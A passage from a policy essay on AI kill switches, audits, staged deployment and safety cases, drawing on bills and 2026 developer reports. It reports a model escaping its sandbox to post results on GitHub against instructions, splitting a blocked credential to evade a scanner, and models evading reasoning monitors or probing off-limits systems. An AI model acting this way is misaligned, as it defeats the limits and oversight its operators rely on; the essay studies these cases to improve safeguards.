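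If a company has both audits and a switch, with *p* at 0.03 and *s* at 0.8, the overall risk is 0.006, less than a third of the risk with either measure alone. The real figure could be higher if the dangers that audits miss are harder than average to stop, or if developers take more risks because they have a switch to fall back on. But someone who wants audits instead of a switch still has to explain why the extra protection doesn't justify having both.

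Comparing *s* alone can make a substitute look worse than it is. Suppose that, in the example of easy and hard cases, audits eliminated every easy case and none of the hard ones. The share of situations that the operator stops would fall from 41% to 1%, although fewer situations would go unstopped and nobody would be worse off. A regulator can avoid this by measuring *s* on the same set of scenarios with the switch and with the substitute.

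### Irreversible harm

Nobody can reverse a mass killing or recall weights that thieves have copied. I don't think irreversibility alone makes the ability to stop a model the only thing that counts for such harms. The harm is the same whether prevention or the switch failed, so what matters is the overall risk. Some irreversible harms also happen too fast for anyone to interrupt, in which case *s* is close to zero under any law and only prevention helps.

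The better argument for testing the ability to stop is that a company can practice using a switch and find some of its faults beforehand, but has no similar way to check in advance that danger is absent. If harm is reversible, a regulator who has overrated audits will see accidents and can tighten the rule, but if it is irreversible, the first accident may come too late to learn from. If audits cut *p* only to 0.06 instead of 0.03, the overall risk doubles to 0.042, yet most years would still pass without an accident. An overrated switch is about as dangerous, since an *s* of 0.6 instead of 0.8 gives a risk of 0.04, but practice may expose the error before an accident happens.

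Requiring a substitute to match the switch's *s* would be too strict, though. If audits somehow cut *p* to 0.001 while *s* stayed at 0.3, the overall risk would be 0.0007, less than a twentieth of the risk with the switch, yet the substitute would still fail that requirement. For irreversible harm, a sensible rule would probably require an overall risk no higher than with a switch, plus some minimum ability to stop in case the estimate of *p* is wrong.

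A substitute that only matches a switch may still not be good enough. At a rate of 0.020 unstopped dangers a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18%, and at 0.021 it is about 19%. Neither figure is tolerable if the danger is a catastrophe.

### How uncertain the numbers would be

Nobody knows *p* or *s* nearly as precisely as the example assumes. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.03, a regulator would need about 100 company-years without a dangerous situation. With five companies that would take 20 years, and the models would change many times in that period. Distinguishing a risk of 0.021 from one of 0.020 by counting outcomes would take roughly 300,000 company-years under each system, by the usual statistical conventions.

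The chance of stopping a model is only slightly easier to study. If a company succeeds in 16 of 20 shutdown drills, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 56% to 94%. An ordinary drill also starts after someone has decided to act, so it doesn't test whether staff would notice a danger. Testers can check that by planting fake dangers, but only of kinds they have thought of.

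The value of *s* also depends on what counts as an incident. A company that stops 30 of 100 serious incidents has an *s* of 0.3. If it also counts 100 trivial incidents and stops them all, its *s* rises to 0.65 with no gain in safety.

The formula is therefore more useful for finding a step where the chance is near zero than for calculating a score. A regulator may not know whether a company's chance of halting a model is 70% or 90%, but it can find out fairly easily whether anyone at the company has the authority to order a halt overnight.

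### The FRONTIER Act's standard

The FRONTIER Act text before the US House of Representatives uses a different test. A developer's safety measures are adequate if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

The standard can be looser or stricter than a requirement to match a kill switch, depending on how useful the model is. Suppose each unstopped danger in the earlier example would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is then $20 billion a year with the switch and $21 billion with audits. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion a year passes in both cases. It would pass even if *p* were 0.03 and no one could stop the model, because the expected loss would be $30 billion. A model with expected benefits of $10 billion a year would fail even with the switch.

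Weighing benefits has the advantage of addressing whether the remaining risk is worth taking, a question that stays open even if audits are shown to be as good as a switch. But it allows a more valuable model to be more dangerous, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk. The bill does not define benefits or explain how to weigh money against lives. Once the benefits outweigh the risk, the standard does not require any further safeguard, even a cheap one.

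On the risk side, the comparison includes only "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the developer's control. A model likely to cause an accident that kills 40 people would not count as a catastrophic risk on that ground.

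The licensed verification organizations (IVOs) would apply this standard. Each applicant for a license would propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find adequate. An IVO would lose its license if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. This would give the IVO a reason to be cautious, and perhaps to insist on a shutdown capability. But it may be hard to establish that a model fell short, because neither a catastrophe nor a year without one proves whether the expected benefits were large enough.

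### Substitutes in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, allow a design to depart from an airworthiness requirement if other factors compensate and "provide an equivalent level of safety". This resembles the test of equal overall risk, since a strength in one part of the design can make up for a missing feature in another. But the FAA must separately find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. The applicant must show compliance, explain how it did so, and let the FAA inspect and test the aircraft.

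If a regulator treated AI models this way, audits could in principle compensate for a missing switch. The regulator would still have to decide whether having no way to stop a model was itself unsafe.

The FAA has an easier task because it has detailed requirements to compare a design with. When they don't cover a novel feature, it writes special conditions meant to give the same level of safety. It can also accept a different method of compliance for surplus military aircraft if strict compliance would be a severe burden and the result is substantially as airworthy. It may rely on the armed forces' experience with the aircraft, whereas a new frontier model has no comparable record. A developer that already ran its model on servers it controlled would also struggle to show that a kill switch was a severe burden.

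A looser rule applies to aircraft already in service. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive that prescribes a remedy. According to the eCFR, anyone may propose an alternative method of compliance, or a different deadline, that gives "an acceptable level of safety", but nobody may use it until the responsible FAA manager approves it. FAA's *Airworthiness Directive (AD)* explains that alternatives are allowed because a directive contains one way to resolve the problem and people may develop others.

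"Acceptable" is a weaker standard than "equivalent", but the directive concerns a known defect, so the FAA can check whether the alternative deals with it. A kill switch is meant partly for dangers that nobody has identified yet, so the weaker standard is a poor model for AI law.

### Substitutes in the workplace

Under American workplace law, an employer who wants to depart from a safety standard can apply to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for a variance. The statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, requires an employer seeking a permanent variance to show "by a preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) that its workplace will be as safe as if it had followed the standard. Employees get notice of the application and can take part in a hearing. An order granting the variance lists the conditions the employer must meet,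 and after six months the employer, the employees or the government can seek to change or revoke it.

Temporary variances are for employers who cannot comply with a standard by the deadline because they lack staff, equipment or time for construction. The employer must take all available steps to protect workers in the meantime and have a program for complying as quickly as practicable. The variance lasts at most a year, and the government can renew it no more than twice. A separate provision allows variances for approved experiments with new safety techniques. A similar provision might suit an AI developer with a promising but unproven alternative to a switch. OSHA explains that a variance does not exempt anyone from a standard, except in cases involving national defense.

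The closest parallel to replacing an off switch is the rule on lockout and tagout. Before repairing a machine, workers normally put a physical lock on the device that cuts off its energy, so that nobody can start it. A tag only warns people not to. OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout eTool* explains that where a lock is possible, an employer may use tags instead only by showing that workers are protected at least as effectively as with locks, which requires safety measures beyond the tag. The shipyard rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) likewise combines a tag with at least one additional measure to match the safety of a lock.

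Audits and incident reports are more like warning tags on a machine than locks, because they inform people but rely on someone to act. The comparison is imperfect, since a lock keeps a stopped machine from starting, while a kill switch stops a running one. Still, workplace regulators have had to decide when information can replace a physical control, and they do not accept information alone.

The lockout rule also has an exception for certain work on systems that have to stay in service. OSHA requires that continuity of service be essential and shutdown impractical, and that the employer follow documented procedures and use special equipment that gives "proven effective protection". An AI company whose model supports hospitals could make a similar case against an abrupt shutdown. By analogy, it would have to prove that its other protection worked, not just that an interruption would be harmful.

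### When an emergency stop would not help

The European Union's new machinery regulation, which replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027, requires most machines to have an emergency stop. It exempts portable hand-held machines and machines for which the device "would not lessen the risk", either because it would not make the machine stop sooner or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger requires. In terms of the formula, a manufacturer need not install a stop that would leave *s* unchanged.

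A developer of open-weight models could make the same argument, since no switch it built would affect downloaded copies. But those copies are out of reach because the developer chose to release the weights. If the law exempted such developers without requiring anything else, a company could escape the mandate by making its model impossible to recall. The European rule partly avoids rewarding this kind of choice, because the manufacturer must still eliminate hazards or minimize the risks through the machine's design.

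The regulation also describes emergency stops as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". This principle would not support dropping either audits or a kill switch on the grounds that a company had the other. Even a machine with excellent guards needs an emergency stop unless an exception applies.

Several other provisions correspond to the later steps of stopping a model. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that might be dangerous if it kept running. For AI, that would include other agents and scheduled tasks. Self-propelled machinery must, where safety requires it, have an emergency brake with fully independent controls in case the main brake fails. A similar backup would be a sensible precaution against a model that interferes with its ordinary shutdown controls.

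Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if they receive no validation signal within a set time. A hosted model could work similarly, running only while its operator kept renewing permission. This would help if the operator lost contact with the model, but not if the operator hadn't noticed a danger and so kept renewing permission.

### What an equivalence clause would need

The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced, has no equivalence clause that would let a company substitute measures that work as well as the required ones. A company with a better idea than the four required capabilities would still have to maintain all four. The Secretary of Homeland Security could perhaps exempt some companies through the yearly revision of definitions, but those companies would then not have to adopt any substitute.

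A clause allowing substitutes would first have to specify the test, since a company could pass a test of overall risk but fail one of its ability to stop the model. It should also put the burden of proof on the company, which knows its own systems best. The harder choice is how strong the proof must be. Under the workplace standard, a regulator who thought it 51% likely that a substitute was as safe as a switch would have to approve it, despite a 49% chance that it was worse. That is a large risk when the harm is irreversible. Under a stricter standard, almost no company might be able to prove that its substitute was safe enough, because the numbers are so uncertain. But this would be a modest burden for hosted models, because a company that failed would only have to keep a switch.

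The evidence should cover every step of the response to a danger. The regulator could choose the scenarios, so that the company did not pick easy ones, and have outside observers time how long the staff took to notice a planted danger, decide what to do and halt the model. Workplace law gives employees a hearing because they bear the risk. The people at risk from a frontier model are much harder to identify, and a public hearing could cover only part of the evidence because the company would want to keep many details secret.

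Approval should expire, probably within a year, because evidence about one model may not apply to the next. It should also lapse when the company makes a major change. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" would be a useful starting point. It covers significant changes in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, if they call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

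Revoking approval is the most awkward part. The six-month wait in workplace law would be far too long after a failed drill or a serious incident, so the regulator would need the power to suspend approval at once. The company would then have neither an approved substitute nor a switch, and the regulator would naturally order it to stop running the model until it had one or the other. The company could obey only if it had kept some way to stop the model.

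## Can staged deployment limit the harm before a stop is needed?

Staged deployment means widening access to a model step by step, with a decision before each step. Refusing the next step doesn't require a kill switch, because the people that step would have reached don't have the model yet. Withdrawing the model from existing users requires some way to stop it, but stopping it is much less disruptive when those users are 200 testers than when they include half the country's hospitals.

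### The usual stages

A developer usually starts with internal use and then lets in a few selected outside testers. Next it sells hosted access, and later it may open the service to everyone. Some developers also publish the weights, either as a last stage or straight away.

The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. Worried about spam and fake news, the company published only the smallest version in February. It released larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The stages limited the size of the model but not who could use it. Because anyone could download each version, OpenAI could delay later releases but not withdraw earlier ones. The delay also didn't stop two young computer scientists from publishing their own copy of the full-sized model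 in August.

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's study of that release, later described six degrees of release, from fully closed through hosted access to fully open. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, so by this definition a model can be deployed long before the public hears of it.

Each stage brings a new danger, so each needs different evidence. A sensible set of requirements might look like this:

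| Stage | What changes | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The model works with real tools on the company's network | Tests of whether it stays within its instructions; a sealed environment, or sandbox, that other strong models have failed to escape; monitoring that can pause it |
| Selected testers | Outsiders use it on their own systems | A record of failures during internal use, with proof that the fixes work; outside tests of dangerous abilities |
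| Hosted access for paying users | Some users are hostile | Expert attempts to get around the safeguards; a working way to suspend accounts |
| General access | Rare faults start to happen often | Enough earlier sessions to reveal such faults; staff who can respond at any hour |
| Open weights | The developer loses control of the copies | Tests of the model without its safeguards, since users can remove them |

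Usually only the company developing a model can stop it from moving to the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's three stages (sandboxed research, internal deployment and external deployment) and a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, top management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The safety group therefore can't block a release, and the managers who can block one also have to consider revenue and competitors.

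The US government became an informal gatekeeper for AI releases in June 2026. OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an opinion piece by a former White House staffer who worked on AI policy, describes a nominally voluntary testing program that had turned into a licensing system. It complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to show to get permission. Officials can stop a dangerous release under such a system, but companies can't prepare the right evidence or easily tell whether officials treat them all alike.

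### Safety cases

A safety case organizes the evidence for a decision like this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for, then argue that it is safe under particular operating conditions. A safety case for a release to 200 vetted testers is therefore little evidence that a release to ten million strangers would be safe. Engineers also usually concentrate on intended use rather than attacks, which would leave a large gap in a safety case for a model that criminals want to misuse.

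A set of claims that Apollo Research, an AI testing organization, plans to examine at OpenAI gives an idea of the structure. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, there are four:

- training did not encourage the model to subvert its developer's controls;
- strong tests do not provoke it into doing so;
- it has not tried to during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

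Much depends on the claim about detection, because if monitors can miss the reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use might mean only that nobody saw the attempts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, gives some reason to worry. It reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

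On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a safeguard that would apply before deployment begins. Developers would need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

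Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, developers would avoid rewarding a model for cheating, use models from the training run to look for holes in the sandbox, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This pause is a small automatic kill switch that would work even while staff were asleep, but only if the monitor detected the problem.

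Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run, which is a stronger check than an advisory group. If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and judge independently, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time. In practice they would read the same documents and work for the same company, so the improvement would be smaller. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff, so that the people with vetoes don't all belong to one level of management.

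OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. They are also one company's plan, and OpenAI would face no legal penalty for dropping them.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on safety cases at all. He considers a stricter system in which a company must convince outside auditors before it deploys a model, and halt development if it can't. One of his objections is that this system acts too late. Thieves might steal a poorly secured company's weights or methods while the model is still in the laboratory, and they would not follow the company's deployment stages. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this by starting during training, but a well-behaved model can still be easy to steal.

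Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Westover expects commercial pressure to lead reviewers to accept weak arguments, rather than refuse such models until someone can make a compelling one, and companies would then carry on with the reviewers' approval. That seems quite likely when the reviewers are the company's own managers. A rule that blocked the next stage after any of several specified failures, such as an escape from the sandbox, would leave less room for persuasion.

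### What a small stage can and can't reveal

Suppose a model has a fault that appears on average once in 100,000 sessions and does $1 million of damage each time. If the sessions are independent, the chance that the fault appears at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

| Sessions | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | $10,000 |
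| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | $1 million |
| 10 million | 100 | Almost 100% | $100 million |

A stage of 1,000 sessions limits the harm very well, but it has a 99% chance of missing the fault. A clean run of 1,000 sessions shows with 95% confidence only that the fault appears less than about once in 330 sessions, and the real rate, one in 100,000, is about 300 times lower. A company that took the clean result as proof of safety and went straight to 10 million sessions should expect 100 accidents.

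To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the company would need about 300,000 sessions. It should expect three accidents in that time, or $3 million of damage, which is far less than $100 million. This is the argument for medium-sized stages. But the company learns about a rare fault mainly by letting it happen to somebody, so the method suits faults whose damage people can repair. If a single occurrence of a fault could kill thousands of people, a small stage would make the disaster less likely but no smaller.

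Smaller stages also give staff more time to stop the model. At 10 million sessions a day, the fault causes an accident about every 14 minutes. If staff took six and a half hours to stop the model after the first accident, as the team in the earlier example did, about 27 more would happen. At 100,000 sessions a day, they would usually stop it before the second accident.

These figures cover only whether the fault appears. If staff recognize only one appearance in ten, they need about 3 million sessions for a 95% chance of catching it. Testers may also use the model differently from the public, so a fault that appears only when a user is trying to commit fraud could stay hidden through a million sessions with honest testers. Simulations can add sessions without endangering anyone, but they may also differ from public use. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on its own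 staff's programming work, and the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor did. That is good evidence about common faults, but 54,000 sessions give only a 42% chance of seeing the one-in-100,000 fault even once.

### Mythos Preview and Astra

Developers have recently staged releases to give defenders a head start. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could discover software vulnerabilities on its own. OpenAI followed with a specialized model for "critical cyber defenders", as Çelebi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber*. Once defenders fix a flaw, attackers can't exploit it, so even a few weeks' lead can have lasting benefits if people install the fixes promptly.

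Astra's rollout in September was similarly staged. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into attacks without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On September 3, it released Astra to a limited set of organizations. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this to Anthropic's handling of Mythos and explained that businesses would get time to address vulnerabilities.

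OpenAI staged both who could use GPT-6 Astra and what they could use it for. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The most advanced cybersecurity work remained limited to a small group of testers, and OpenAI planned to extend it to more defenders later through a program called Daybreak Blue.

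OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the model's cybersecurity skills. Ordinary customers would use a model with these skills, so safeguards had to keep them from the dangerous ones. In the company's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defenses, including automatic classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts. Still, a jailbreak that beat them all would give an ordinary customer abilities that the company meant only for its testers, a risk it could avoid by not giving that customer access to the model.

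OpenAI also had evidence about what Astra would do unprompted. In simulations based on the attack on Hugging Face, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is a big improvement, but even 300 tests without an attempt could not rule out a rate just under 1%. A monitor also checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorized. In ChatGPT, the user may then review the action and continue, while a task running through the developer interface simply stops. OpenAI can therefore stop the model during a task, and a false alarm interrupts only that task.

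The rollout's speed is its least convincing part. A few days of heavy use may well reveal common faults, but a break-in can go unnoticed for weeks. Even this short wait annoyed customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for the staggered rollout and promised broader access soon. A legal minimum for each stage, measured in sessions as well as days, would make the wait easier to defend because competitors would have to wait too.

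### Harm before release

Staged deployment can't protect people from damage a model does before or during the first stage. An example OpenAI described in July 2026 shows how useful a small stage can be and how it can go wrong.

OpenAI let some of its staff use a new model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures that its earlier tests had missed. While working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the model found a better method. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest rules called for a public submission, so the model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one and posted the method on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already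 seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

The leak did no obvious harm because it revealed only a training method. But if the model had posted a password or instructions for a weapon, closing the submission would have come just as late. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran.

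OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also built a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. Staging worked in the sense that only a few employees had the model and OpenAI could take it back. The company might not have found these failures otherwise, because its tests had missed them. But the model still had a route to the internet that OpenAI thought it had closed, so the number of users was a poor measure of how many people the model could affect. The attack on Hugging Face, also in July, likewise came from inside a company's testing.

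The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, also warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were emerging earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. For Astra, the company added an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as its developer intends and could block internal use. But the risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers externally deployed models and only "in some cases" internal ones.

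David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety employee who helped draft its *Preparedness Framework*, thinks releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge is no longer enough for AI this powerful. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he wants laboratories to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning.

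Putting the first decision before internal use would reduce early exposure but not eliminate it, because someone has to run the model to gather evidence for that decision. The developer therefore needs a way to halt the model from the first test onward, even if it never plans to release the model.

### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the downloaded copies. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, so a refusal rate like Astra's would offer little protection.

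If downloaded copies ran 10 million sessions, the one-in-100,000 fault would appear about 100 times, but the developer would see none of those sessions and would have to rely on users to report problems. It could publish a corrected version after a report, but it couldn't make anyone switch. A model can also become more dangerous after its release, as people connect it to better tools. The developer's last dependable chance to control the risk is therefore before publication.

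There are good reasons to publish weights anyway. Researchers can study a model's internals without the company's permission, and may find faults that its own staff missed. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records elsewhere. Defenders can use the model without waiting for an invitation to a testing program. Open weights also protect users if a kill switch is abused or used by mistake, as its critics fear. When Anthropic disabled two models for everyone in June 2026 because of a government order, people running downloaded models were not affected.

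Supporters of open release also argue that the risk of releasing a model should be judged against what people can already do. If similar weights are already public, withholding one more set gives up these benefits and prevents very little harm. This argument is persuasive for a model well behind the frontier, but much weaker for the first model with a new and dangerous ability, because no comparable model is public yet.

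Developers can get some of the advantages of both hosted access and open weights by offering a model as a hosted service for several months before publishing its weights. They could see how people use it and fix faults while there is only one version to fix. Outsiders could try retraining it to find out what it does without safeguards. GPT-2's release suggests that rivals limit how long such a delay is useful, although far fewer people could replicate a frontier model today than could replicate GPT-2 in 2019.

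The earlier test for substitutes gives a rough idea of how strict the decision should be. In the invented example, a company with a kill switch still had a 2% chance each year of a danger that nobody stopped. If nobody can stop the downloaded copies, the chance of danger arising at all must be no more than 2% a year to match that. Many small models would probably meet this standard easily, but a model with Astra's skill at breaking into well-protected systems would find it very hard.

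## Can safety audits show that a model is safe or can be stopped?

When a developer releases a model in stages, its managers usually judge whether the evidence justifies the next stage. An audit lets an outsider check their judgment. But people use "audit" for three different kinds of review, and a company can do well in any of them without anyone having tried to turn off its model.

### Three jobs called an audit

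A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company with no way to stop its model can therefore pass if its framework doesn't require one. If the framework requires that staff be able to halt any model within 30 minutes, the auditor can find out who is on duty at night, read the procedure and look up how long past halts took. If it requires only an appropriate response to incidents, the auditor can confirm little more than that a response team exists.

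An adequacy assessment judges whether the company's measures are good enough for the risk. The assessor can object that the framework has no shutdown procedure, or that a 30-minute shutdown is too slow for a model that could break into another company's systems in ten. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this kind of work in 2025 when it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. Such evidence can expose a gap in a shutdown plan, such as an omitted data center, but it can't establish that the plan works, because employees may sincerely believe in a procedure that would fail.

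Direct testing examines the model itself. Testers might ask it to find flaws in software, give it chances to cheat, or watch what it does when someone tries to switch it off. These tests can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but good behavior is evidence only about the situations tested. A model that accepts shutdown in every test will probably be easier to halt, but the tests don't show whether the company knows where all the copies are running or whether its staff can be reached outside working hours.

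### The FRONTIER Act's two levels

The FRONTIER Act text before the US House of Representatives lets large developers choose and pay the auditor for their yearly compliance audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts on frontier-model safety, but doesn't need a license. The auditor gets access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, though the company can make it read documents on the premises and restrict its note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

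The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with its framework. A company that kept most of its promises might meet that description even if it didn't follow its shutdown procedure. But the auditor must describe any material deviation, so the failure would probably appear in the report. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible for the framework. That assessment could reveal that the safety chief can't order a halt without the chief executive's permission.

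A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), which has the wider task of judging whether the safety measures are adequate. The IVO's assessment covers internal use as well as released models. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the company and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The company must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request, and the report must describe any important limit on what the IVO could see. If the company refused to let an IVO watch a test shutdown, the IVO could record the refusal. The refusal could also cost the company up to $1 million a day if the assessment reasonably required the test.

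A license applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding sources. Besides revoking a license over inadequately protected models, the Under Secretary must revoke it if the plan was materially misleading, if the IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if a change compromises its independence. Obsolete methods are also grounds for revocation, which is sensible because tests that worked on older models may not work on newer ones.

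After each report, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will carry out the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the plan is enough. The Act penalizes a developer for not responding, but not for declining to make a recommended change. The Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory. Without such a rule, an IVO could recommend a working kill switch every six months and the company could refuse every time, receiving only an unfavorable opinion in the government's files.

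The procedure is faster in an emergency. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, which may be long after the danger began. If a model needs six hours to do serious damage, as in the earlier example, a referral at the deadline would come far too late. A conscientious IVO would refer the matter immediately, but the company would still need a way to halt the model.

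### State laws and the European code

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require third-party audits for large AI developers. The requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it could displace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit took place.

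The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes "are actually operating as intended". A shutdown procedure that existed only on paper would fail that test, but a company could avoid the test by leaving shutdown out of its framework. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the company must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send it to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The higher figure is at most 0.6% of a covered company's yearly revenue.

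California took a milder approach with two laws that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to work out how to designate IVOs. The federal bill uses the same name, but under SB 813 no developer has to hire an IVO, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also calls the scheme voluntary.

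An early, stronger version of SB 813, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certification from those that fell short. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would have given companies a good reason to seek certification, but it could also have protected a company whose certifier had made a mistake. Under the signed law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. This protects victims better but gives companies less reason to volunteer for audits.

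BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected that a state framework for IVOs was premature because California had no general requirement for private companies to undergo AI audits. BSA has a fair point about the order, but if California waited until it required audits to decide who was qualified to do them, the first audits would probably be poor.

The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors instead of developers. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they can't audit their own work or assign anyone who had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit in the previous 12 months. The report must list what the auditor couldn't examine, which would be useful if that included the shutdown controls. But the law requires the auditor to give the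 report only to the company.

The law's conflict-of-interest rule is also weak. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company later has a reason to be lenient.

The European Union relies more on direct testing. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose a systemic risk, signatories agree that independent evaluators will test the model in addition to their own staff. They can skip outside testing if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. The second exemption is a practical answer to a shortage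 of evaluators, but it excuses developers from outside testing when nobody else understands the risk.

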